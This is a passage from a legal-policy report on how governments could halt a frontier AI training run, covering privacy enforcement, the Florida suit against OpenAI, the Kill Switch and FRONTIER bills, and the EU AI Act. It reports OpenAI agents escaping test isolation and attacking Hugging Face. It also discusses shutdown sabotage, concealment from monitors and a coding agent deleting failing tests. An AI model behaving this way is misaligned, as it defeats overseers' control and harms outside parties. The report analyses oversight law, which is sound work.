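The developer could cite *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Commerce Department had said it wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court found this reason contrived and inconsistent with the evidence of how the department had made its decision, and sent the matter back. But the Court also accepted that officials may have unstated reasons as well as a valid stated one, so the EPA head's remark would help the developer but not settle the case.

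The government would reply that the turbines endanger people nearby whatever the chips are computing. It could rely on *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), which concerned a California law blocking new nuclear plants until there was an approved way to dispose of their waste. Federal law left radiation safety to the federal government, so the state could not have blocked the plants to protect against radiation. The Supreme Court upheld the law because California was also concerned about the cost of plants that might have nowhere to send their waste, and because the justices declined to search for the legislators' true motive.

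That reply is persuasive if the pollution would justify the same order against any other site. In the xAI case, for example, the NAACP estimated that the 33 turbines could emit about 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and said that only the 14 smallest had appropriate controls. A judge can assess evidence like this without deciding what an unfinished model might do. If the agency had ignored similar turbines at a nearby steel mill, the developer's claim of pretext would be stronger.

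An order justified by pollution also has to end once the pollution is under control. In March 2026, xAI's subsidiary obtained a permit for a different set of turbines in Southaven, with at least some pollution controls. The developer in the test run could do the same, or switch to grid power, and resume training without changing the model. If the EPA then tried to keep the site closed, the developer could cite that as its best evidence that the order was never about air pollution.

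## Halts for breach of privacy and consumer law

Privacy law gives some authorities direct power over the personal data used in training. In 2024, regulators in Brazil and Ireland used it to make Meta and X stop training AI on certain users' posts, which is probably the closest any public authority has come to ordering a halt to training. In September 2026, Florida invoked consumer law, which covers how a company treats its customers, to try to stop OpenAI from developing new models.

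### Brazil, Ireland and Cologne

On June 26, 2024, Meta began applying a privacy policy that let it train generative AI on its Brazilian users' public posts. Six days later Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, used the country's general data protection law to order Meta to suspend that part of the policy and stop using the data. The ANPD had preliminary evidence that Meta lacked a valid legal ground for using the posts, had explained the change poorly, had made it hard to object and had not protected children's data. The ANPD justified acting before it finished investigating by citing an imminent risk of serious harm to people's rights that would be irreparable or hard to repair.

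The fine for disobeying was 50,000 reais a day (about $9,000 at the time), which is trivial for Meta. The company complied anyway and temporarily withdrew its generative AI features from Brazil. The ANPD lifted the suspension on August 30, after 59 days, once Meta had agreed to notify users, simplify the opt-out and leave out minors' data for the time being.

In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked the Irish High Court to make X stop using Europeans' public posts to train xAI's chatbot, Grok. The commission leads enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) against many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It applied under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which it had never used before. The section covers cases where the commission sees an urgent need to protect people's rights.

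X called the proposed order unwarranted, but within days, on August 8, it promised the court to stop using the European posts it had processed for Grok between May 7 and August 1. The commission ended the case on September 4, when X made the promise permanent, so no judge decided whether the training had been illegal. In April 2025 the commission opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok.

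Meta had postponed similar plans for Europe in June 2024 at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission. In April 2025 it announced that it would start training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts on May 27. A German consumer organization asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an interim injunction, and the court refused on May 23.

German law presumes urgency when consumer groups bring such cases, so the main dispute was whether Meta's plan was lawful. After a summary examination, the judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training, that no less intrusive method would work as well, and that safeguards such as an opt-out limited the intrusion. The Irish commission had also decided not to intervene. The parties could not appeal the ruling.

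An applicant can lose the presumption of urgency by waiting too long to file. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected a Dutch foundation's request to stop the same training for this reason.

In all three places the dispute was about particular people's data, and the companies could still train on other data. Meta released Llama 3.1, then its largest model, three weeks into the Brazilian suspension, and xAI released Grok-2 five days after X's promise to the Irish court. Both models may have been nearly finished when the regulators acted, but neither measure would have stopped a training run that didn't use the disputed data.

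A European regulator could go further. The Irish commission asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, how the GDPR applies to AI models. In a December 2024 opinion, the board accepted that a regulator may order a company to erase unlawfully processed data or, if that is not enough and the step is proportionate, the model itself.

### The Federal Trade Commission and model deletion

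The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fills part of the gap by enforcing a ban on unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is *deceptive* if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is *unfair* if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The Institute for Law & AI lists these powers among the more promising ones for overseeing frontier AI.

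The FTC has used privacy and consumer laws to make companies delete models. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company told users that it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they turned the feature on, but it had switched the feature on by default for most of them. It also kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and any face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.

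The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and its staff followed or confronted customers whom the system wrongly matched. The FTC argued that using the technology without reasonable precautions was unfair. In a 2023 settlement, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on such surveillance and agreed to delete the images it had collected and any models derived from them.

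Deletion deprives a company of what it gained by breaking the law, and the threat of it may deter others. But the model may already have caused harm by the time an agency orders its deletion. Everalbum introduced face recognition in 2017, four years before its order, and Rite Aid had already stopped using its system in 2020. Both orders were settlements, so neither company tested in court whether the FTC could impose deletion on a developer that refused.

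The FTC would use section 13(b) of its founding statute to stop an activity under way. It can ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction if it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" a law it enforces. It doesn't have to post a bond. If it wins the injunction before starting its main case, it must start that case within 20 days.

Suppose the developer in the test run promised its customers never to train on their private conversations, and on day 60 the FTC learns that the developer has been doing so since day 45. This would be an ordinary case of deception, and a judge could that day forbid further use of the conversations. The developer could then remove them from the remaining data and continue the run.

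But the model would already have learned from the conversations. If the judge also ordered the developer to undo that, the developer could return to its checkpoint from day 45 and repeat 15 days of training. This would cost $90 million at $6 million a day and move the finish from day 120 to day 135. If the developer had mixed the conversations into the data from the start, it would have no checkpoint from before the model trained on them. It would have to begin again, lose the $360 million already spent and finish on day 180. Under either order, the chips could be running again the next morning, and the new model might be just as dangerous.

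The FTC must also choose to bring the case. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, after the Trump administration told it to review past actions that might burden AI innovation. Under that policy, the FTC could still pursue a company for breaking a privacy promise, but it seems unlikely to ask a court to stop a frontier training run on general safety grounds.

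### Florida's request to stop new OpenAI models

State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has gone furthest. He sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. Four of the ten counts in the complaint, which his office published, rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others allege negligence, product defects, fraud and public nuisance. Uthmeier accused OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe while it encouraged self-harm, gave advice on violence and collected children's data without parental consent.

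The complaint sought damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and permanent injunctions against the alleged practices, including misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks. It did not seek an order to stop OpenAI from developing models.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that the allegations raised questions of federal law because they referred to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Uthmeier replied that all the claims were under Florida law and that the federal statute only helped to show an unfair practice, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that the federal judge agreed that the court lacked jurisdiction and sent the case back to state court in September.

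On September 28, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County circuit court for a temporary injunction, Florida's name for a preliminary injunction. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, gives the fullest account of what the state wants the court to order:

- OpenAI may not develop new AI models without independent safety guardrails.
- Minors in Florida may not use ChatGPT.
- OpenAI may not collect data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards.
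- OpenAI may not misrepresent ChatGPT's safety, reliability or accuracy.
- ChatGPT must stop prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. The motion also takes aim at its human-like manner, including its use of the first person.

Other accounts of the first demand differ slightly. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* refers to "third-party guardrails" and includes Altman among the targets. Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, describes a temporary stop until additional safety measures are in place.

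The wording matters because "guardrails" could mean an outside auditor, a filter on the model's answers or secure isolation during tests. OpenAI would need to know which it had to adopt and who would decide whether it was adequate. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order to make a company's data security "reasonable" because the order did not tell the company what to do or stop doing. A Florida judge need not follow that decision, but Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail.

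Much of Uthmeier's new evidence concerns AI agents. The most serious incident is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another during an internal test, found a way to communicate and get online. Seven hundred of them helped break into Hugging Face's systems. The motion also cites attempts to hack US government websites and a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that most of the incidents investigated so far had caused no known harm outside the companies.

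Uthmeier also relied on OpenAI's own words. Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive had proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and that the companies coordinate checks on their models' capabilities, and Altman had endorsed the idea. In the motion, Uthmeier therefore calls the requested injunction a rare one that the defendants "have publicly endorsed". The argument is rhetorically effective but legally weak, because a company can favor a common rule for its industry without agreeing to a court order that leaves its competitors free to continue.

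OpenAI made a similar point in its public answer. Its spokesperson said that safe development starts with what companies do themselves, and that OpenAI wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company."

OpenAI had also recently announced that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards and alignment. Florida can argue that this makes a court-ordered pause less of a burden, while OpenAI can argue that it makes an order less urgent. Florida can reply that OpenAI may end a voluntary pause at any time.

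No ruling on the motion has been reported. Uthmeier filed it 119 days after the original suit, almost exactly the planned length of the test run. The case was in federal court for much of that time.

### Eight more states

Several other states had also subpoenaed OpenAI over its users' safety by mid-June, Fortune (2026) reported. On October 14, eight state attorneys general sued. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young users.

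These allegations concern a product that millions of people already use. If the states prove them, a court could require warnings, age checks or changes to the chatbot, but none of these would stop OpenAI from training its next model. CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* mentions a suit more closely related to development, in which nonprofit groups claim that companies including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks.

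### What a plaintiff must prove against the test run

Suppose a state attorney general asks a court on day 60 to stop the test run because the finished model could help criminals attack hospitals. The developer has kept its privacy promises, and no customer has used the model. The state would have to show a legal wrong, a likely harm, a causal link between the training and that harm, and a reason paying damages later would not be enough.

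The greatest difficulty is establishing that training is a legal wrong. Florida's consumer act covers conduct in "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing something of value, and training isn't on that list. The state's product defect claims in the OpenAI case also concern ChatGPT as it reaches the public.

Florida could reasonably reply that its courts must interpret the act liberally, and that the act allows an injunction against someone who is likely to violate it as well as someone who already has. The complaint also lists "designing" a dangerous product without adequate safety testing among OpenAI's unfair practices. If a developer had announced a release date and was skipping its tests, a judge might see the training as preparation for an unfair sale. On day 60, though, the developer still has two months to test the model,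 add safeguards or decide not to release it.

The state can also act on misleading statements. A developer that tells the public it will pause training at a dangerous capability, then secretly continues, may be deceiving its customers. The usual remedy is to make the developer correct the statement. To stop the training as well, the state would have to explain why a correction would not be enough to protect consumers, and that explanation would again depend on the danger of the model.

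Public nuisance is more flexible. It covers conditions that threaten public health and safety, and a court can sometimes act before the injury occurs. But judges usually want strong evidence that the injury is coming, and some distrust the theory. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, refusing to extend nuisance law to the sale of a lawful product.

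Proving likely harm is also hard. The state could show a judge what earlier models have done and how the half-trained model scored on tests, but it would be predicting the behavior of a model that does not exist yet. To sue in federal court over a threatened injury, a private plaintiff would also have to show that the injury is "certainly impending," as the Supreme Court required in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Few individuals could show this about an unfinished model.

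The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence that a model can do harm before its release, because it happened during an internal test and the victim was an outside company. Developers also train models by having them act in simulated environments, so a badly isolated run could cause similar damage on day 60. A plaintiff with logs showing that the test run's model tried to leave its environment would have a far better case than one with only a forecast of harm.

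Even then, the developer could dispute causation, because adjusting a model's weights harms nobody directly. For the model to help attack a hospital, the developer would have to release it or a thief would have to steal it, and a criminal would then have to get past its safeguards. Each step gives the judge a narrower alternative to a halt, such as forbidding release, requiring better security or cutting the training environment off from the internet. Judges are supposed to order no more than is needed to prevent the harm, so the state would have to show that these alternatives would fail. It could show this if the model had already escaped from an environment that the developer thought secure.

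Inadequacy of damages is the easiest element to prove when the feared harm is large, because money cannot replace lives and a developer could not pay for a catastrophe. Privacy plaintiffs can argue something similar, since a company cannot easily remove what a model has learned from their data. Florida courts have sometimes excused the state from proving irreparable harm where a statute authorizes the injunction, but private plaintiffs don't have that advantage. When a man asked a Vermont court to stop software updates that he said would destroy four "autonomous presences", the court noted that a temporary restraining order requires immediate and irreparable injury to the applicant, according to the Vermont Judiciary.

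Uthmeier has already lost one request of this kind. In August 2025 a federal judge refused to order Snapchat to keep children off its service, finding that the Florida law on minors' accounts was probably unconstitutional (Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025)). An appeals court later let the state enforce the law while litigation continued. The refusal is more relevant to the demand to keep minors off ChatGPT than to the demand about new models, but it shows that a judge may refuse temporary relief on legal grounds alone, however serious the harm.

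A state court would also have to consider whether it can halt training in another state. The test run's chips are in Texas, where training is lawful. A Florida judge with jurisdiction over the developer could order it to act outside Florida, but the developer would cite *BMW v. Gore* (1996), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a company in order to change its lawful conduct in other states. An order covering only what the developer sells to Floridians would avoid this objection but would not stop the training.

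Courts also normally require private plaintiffs to post security to cover the defendant's losses in case the injunction turns out to be wrong. For a 30-day halt of the test run, the developer could ask for $180 million, the cost of its idle chips. A judge may set a much lower figure. Florida's rules also let a judge excuse the state from posting security, so a public official is a more realistic plaintiff than a nonprofit group or a neighbor.

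## US laws and bills on frontier AI

A legislature could remove most of these obstacles by giving an official express power to halt training, but no American legislature has done so. Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois make developers disclose information, report incidents or hire auditors. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). At least one bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let an official suspend a model's development.

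### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. If each of the test run's accelerators sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the run passes 10²⁶ operations on day 29. These developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock 2025) describes SB 53 as a light-touch law requiring protocols that every frontier developer already publishes.

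SB 53 gives no official the power to suspend training, but it requires developers to follow their own frameworks. If the test run's developer had promised in its framework to pause if the model reached a dangerous capability, and then kept training, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, which is the cost of four hours of the run. The developer could also rewrite its framework, as long as it published the change and a justification. An earlier version of the bill would have required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

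New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it would have let the attorney general seek an injunction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. Even the original ban covered only deployment, so it would not have stopped a training run.

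Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit may find that a developer has ignored its own safety rules, but that finding does not stop a training run.

### The federal effort to override state laws

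On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. Bullock explains that the order cannot itself override a state law. It directs the Justice Department to sue states, the Commerce Department to list "onerous" laws, and other agencies to look for grants they could withhold. The signed order does not name SB 53, which a leaked draft had criticized, but Bullock still thought SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably become targets.

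The Justice Department's lawsuits would rely partly on the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how much states may burden interstate trade. Bullock considers this argument weak against the current laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives unless it discriminates against out-of-state businesses. A state power to halt training could pass that test if it treated all developers alike. But under an older test, courts can strike down a law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefit. A halt order would be more vulnerable to that test than a disclosure rule, because idling a cluster costs far more than writing a report.

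Congress can override state laws directly. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas do not include a power to halt training, so a state might still be able to create one. On November 19, Trahan outlined a revision that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones, but no new bill text had been published by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

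### California's vetoed shutdown duty

In 2024, California nearly enacted SB 1047, which would have applied to AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which the bill defined to include stopping the training itself. The developer would also have had to document the conditions under which it would carry out a shutdown. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers training these models.

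No official could have ordered the shutdown directly. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. On day 60 of the test run, the maximum penalty would have been $36 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, also wrote SB 53, which omits the shutdown duty.

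### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would authorize the secretary of homeland security to order the shutdown of an AI system. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the detailed rules, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

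The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to third parties, and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Covered companies would have to keep the ability to stop inference (running a trained model to produce answers), cut off users, suspend accounts, and shut the system down.

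They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. Four kinds of event qualify, provided they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
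- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last of these is very broad. The bill gives serious examples, such as a model gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, but the definition is not limited to them. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing an unintended goal.

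Once the secretary determines that an incident has occurred, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the secretary may order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site.

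The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force during the review. The secretary has five days to answer, and the request is denied if the secretary doesn't answer by then. The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order. The penalty is up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. Both penalties require notice and an opportunity for a hearing first.

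The duty to preserve the weights fills one of the gaps that Perez found in existing stop laws. But the bill sets no end date for an order and no terms for lifting it.

### Would it stop the test run?

The test run passes the $100 million threshold on day 17 but does not meet the bill's other conditions, because the model has no users and no revenue. The developer's income from older models would not count toward the $500 million revenue requirement, since that revenue must come from the covered technology itself. The bill would not cover even a very successful new model until the January after its release.

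The government could argue that successive models are versions of one system, such as a chatbot service. The bill also requires the department to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year, so the department might try to include unreleased models in a future rule. A court would then have to decide whether "update" allows the department to drop a condition that Congress wrote into the definition.

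Another problem is that the secretary can act only after an incident, and a test result suggesting what the model might do on day 120 does not count as one. If the model hid an ability from a monitor during training, the secretary might be able to argue that this was an incident, but the developer could reply that its training environments are a form of structured testing.

The sponsors presented the bill as a response to the Anthropic export order and the Hugging Face attack, but it might not have applied to either. Fable 5 had been available for only three days when Commerce acted, so it had earned nothing in the previous year. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The department could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left.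 The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, which may explain why the bill does not clearly cover it.

The bill is before the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

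### The FRONTIER Act's power over development

Obernolte introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on the same day as Lieu's bill. Obernolte's bill has five original cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the model has no users and has caused no harm.

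A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only certain kinds of incident, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The risk is *imminent* if it is "present or impending".

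Read literally, these definitions require only the risk, not the harm, to be present or near. The secretary could therefore argue on day 60 that the test run already creates a foreseeable risk. The developer would reply that Congress must have meant "imminent" to add something, and that a half-trained model on isolated chips does not yet threaten anyone. The secretary's reading fits the words better, but the developer's fits the heading "emergency orders". How useful the bill would be for stopping a training run depends largely on which reading a court would accept.

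The secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination and could last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too close. It would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of that request. The government would have to show "adequate evidence", as it does for the nuclear regulator's emergency suspensions.

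A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding. Every order must state the criteria for lifting it, and the secretary has 14 days to answer a request to lift it.

Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the secretary issued a final one. If a provisional order came on day 60, the test run's developer could spend $270 million on idle chips before a judge considered the evidence. A final order issued just before day 105 could last until about day 195 and bring the total to $810 million, more than the whole run would cost.

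Disobeying the order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, more than the run's daily cost of $6 million, and willful violators could face ten years in prison. The order binds the developer wherever it trains. It also binds anyone who knowingly helps continue the run, such as a cloud company that supplies a replacement cluster.

Section 8 would also be the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the head of the Environmental Protection Agency shut down a site's turbines largely for that reason, the order would be unenforceable. Commerce could still use export controls to keep a model from foreign spies, but a developer would have a new argument against those controls whenever officials also cited catastrophic risk.

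### Testing first, or a ban

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to let the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would owe at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Because the ban applies only to deployment, the developer could still finish the training run. The department could demand code, training data and weights. It would also propose a permanent oversight system, which could include licenses, monitoring of computing hardware, and nationalization if superintelligence seemed likely.

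Senator Bernie Sanders, who also proposed the data center moratorium, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Greg Casar in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The pause would probably stop the test run without requiring an official to find that the model was dangerous. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

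| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | Training covered? | Review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Conditions in the developer's own protocol, or a violation of the act | The developer, or a court at the attorney general's request | Yes | A court considers the case before ordering anything | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident outside testing | Homeland security secretary | Not expressly | Petition within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit | In House committee |
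| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Yes | Hearing; federal district court in Washington after a final order | Introduced July 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Failure to take part in testing | Energy Department | No, only deployment | Ordinary review of agency decisions | Introduced 2025, not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, precursor traits or advanced development | Congress, for the whole class | Yes | Constitutional challenge | Introduced September 2026, not law |

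### For and against a halt statute

Supporters of a dedicated statute often begin their case with the June order against Anthropic. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, Lieu's staff complain that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law", and Lieu asks for "clear authority and process". Anthropic similarly said, as quoted by Perez, that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

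Some supporters also make a commercial case. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that allow cars to go fast, and expects developers with good controls to win customers. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. The poll is weaker evidence of support for the bill's other half, because a voter may want companies to have an off switch without wanting the government to control it.

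Perez offers some evidence on whether a duty to build in a shutdown capability matters more than the authority to order a shutdown. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents of AI harm reviewed, the system was not stopped. Where someone could have stopped it in principle, the obstacles were mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. Two language models classified the incidents, so the proportions are rough. For agents, the results favor the duty to build in a shutdown capability. Training is different because developers already pause runs routinely, but the government lacks the authority to make them do so.

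Opponents fear political misuse. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026), which the Baltimore radio station WCBM reposted from the conservative site Townhall, warns that the Kill Switch bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". The secretary must first find that an incident has occurred, so this is an overstatement, but the definition of loss of control is loose enough that a hostile secretary could find an incident at almost any large developer. Under either House bill, the president can dismiss the official who decides, and the FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary overrule the department's AI security chief. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes it easy to imagine an administration using such a power to win an unrelated dispute.

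Supporters can answer that officials already use vaguer laws, with no published criteria and little review. This is a good defense of the FRONTIER Act, which would restrict the use of those laws, but a poor one of the Kill Switch Act, which would leave them in place and add a new power.

A mistaken stop can also do harm. Perez notes that stopping an escalator without cause can injure its riders, and stopping an AI system could similarly harm customers who depend on it. The Kill Switch bill therefore directs the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems when it writes its rules. A mistaken halt to training would affect fewer people, but the developer could lose money on idle chips and lose its lead over competitors, and neither House bill provides compensation. According to Biometric Update, the White House has warned that heavy regulation could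 weaken the United States in its competition with China.

The risk of a mistaken halt matters less when the disaster a halt might prevent is larger. A 45-day halt that costs $270 million is worthwhile against a disaster causing $1 billion in damage, the FRONTIER Act's minimum, only if it lowers the chance of the disaster by at least 27 percentage points. For a disaster causing $100 billion in damage, a reduction of 0.27 percentage points is enough. In either case, the halt has to lead to a repair, because a model that resumes training unchanged is as dangerous as before.

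## Powers in the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Vietnam

The European Union, South Korea and Vietnam have gone further than Congress by passing laws that let officials stop some AI models or systems. The United Kingdom has no such law, but its ministers have emergency powers broad enough to cover almost any activity. The comparison below assumes that the test run's cluster is in each place in turn, instead of Texas, and that the developer plans to sell the finished model there.

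### The Commission's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes AI systems, such as a tool for screening job applicants, from the general-purpose models they may be built on. National authorities supervise most systems, while the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the models through its AI Office.

The Commission's strongest power over a model is in Article 93. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request a provider (the company that develops a model and puts it on the market) to:

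- comply with the act's basic duties for general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

A *systemic risk* is a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, for example to public health or safety.

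A provider that refuses a request from the Commission faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since August 2, 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. If the test run's developer earned $10 billion a year, the maximum fine would be $300 million, the cost of 50 days of training.

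The technology lawyer Barry Scannell told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. The wording of Article 93 contradicts the first claim. But Scannell has a point about enforcement, because the Commission depends on the provider to carry out the restriction, and people who had already downloaded a model would still be able to use it.

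The Commission may also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before making a request. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding. A developer could offer to pause training. This may be the act's most direct route to a legally binding pause, but the Commission cannot force a developer to make that offer.

### Does the act cover an unfinished model?

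The Commission's powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model all concern its availability, and on day 60 the test run's developer has made nothing available. At most, the Commission could use these powers to forbid a future release. To affect the training, it would have to use its power to demand risk reduction and argue that nothing less than a pause would reduce the risk enough.

The Commission would first have to show that the AI Act applies. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Under Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, providers' obligations should apply once the model is on the market. On these provisions alone, the Commission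 would have no authority over the test run.

But other parts of the act require providers to tell the Commission about large models early. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have capabilities that create systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The test run passes the threshold on day 3 and exceeds it twentyfold by day 60. The developer can calculate this before the run starts, so its notification is due by about day 15.

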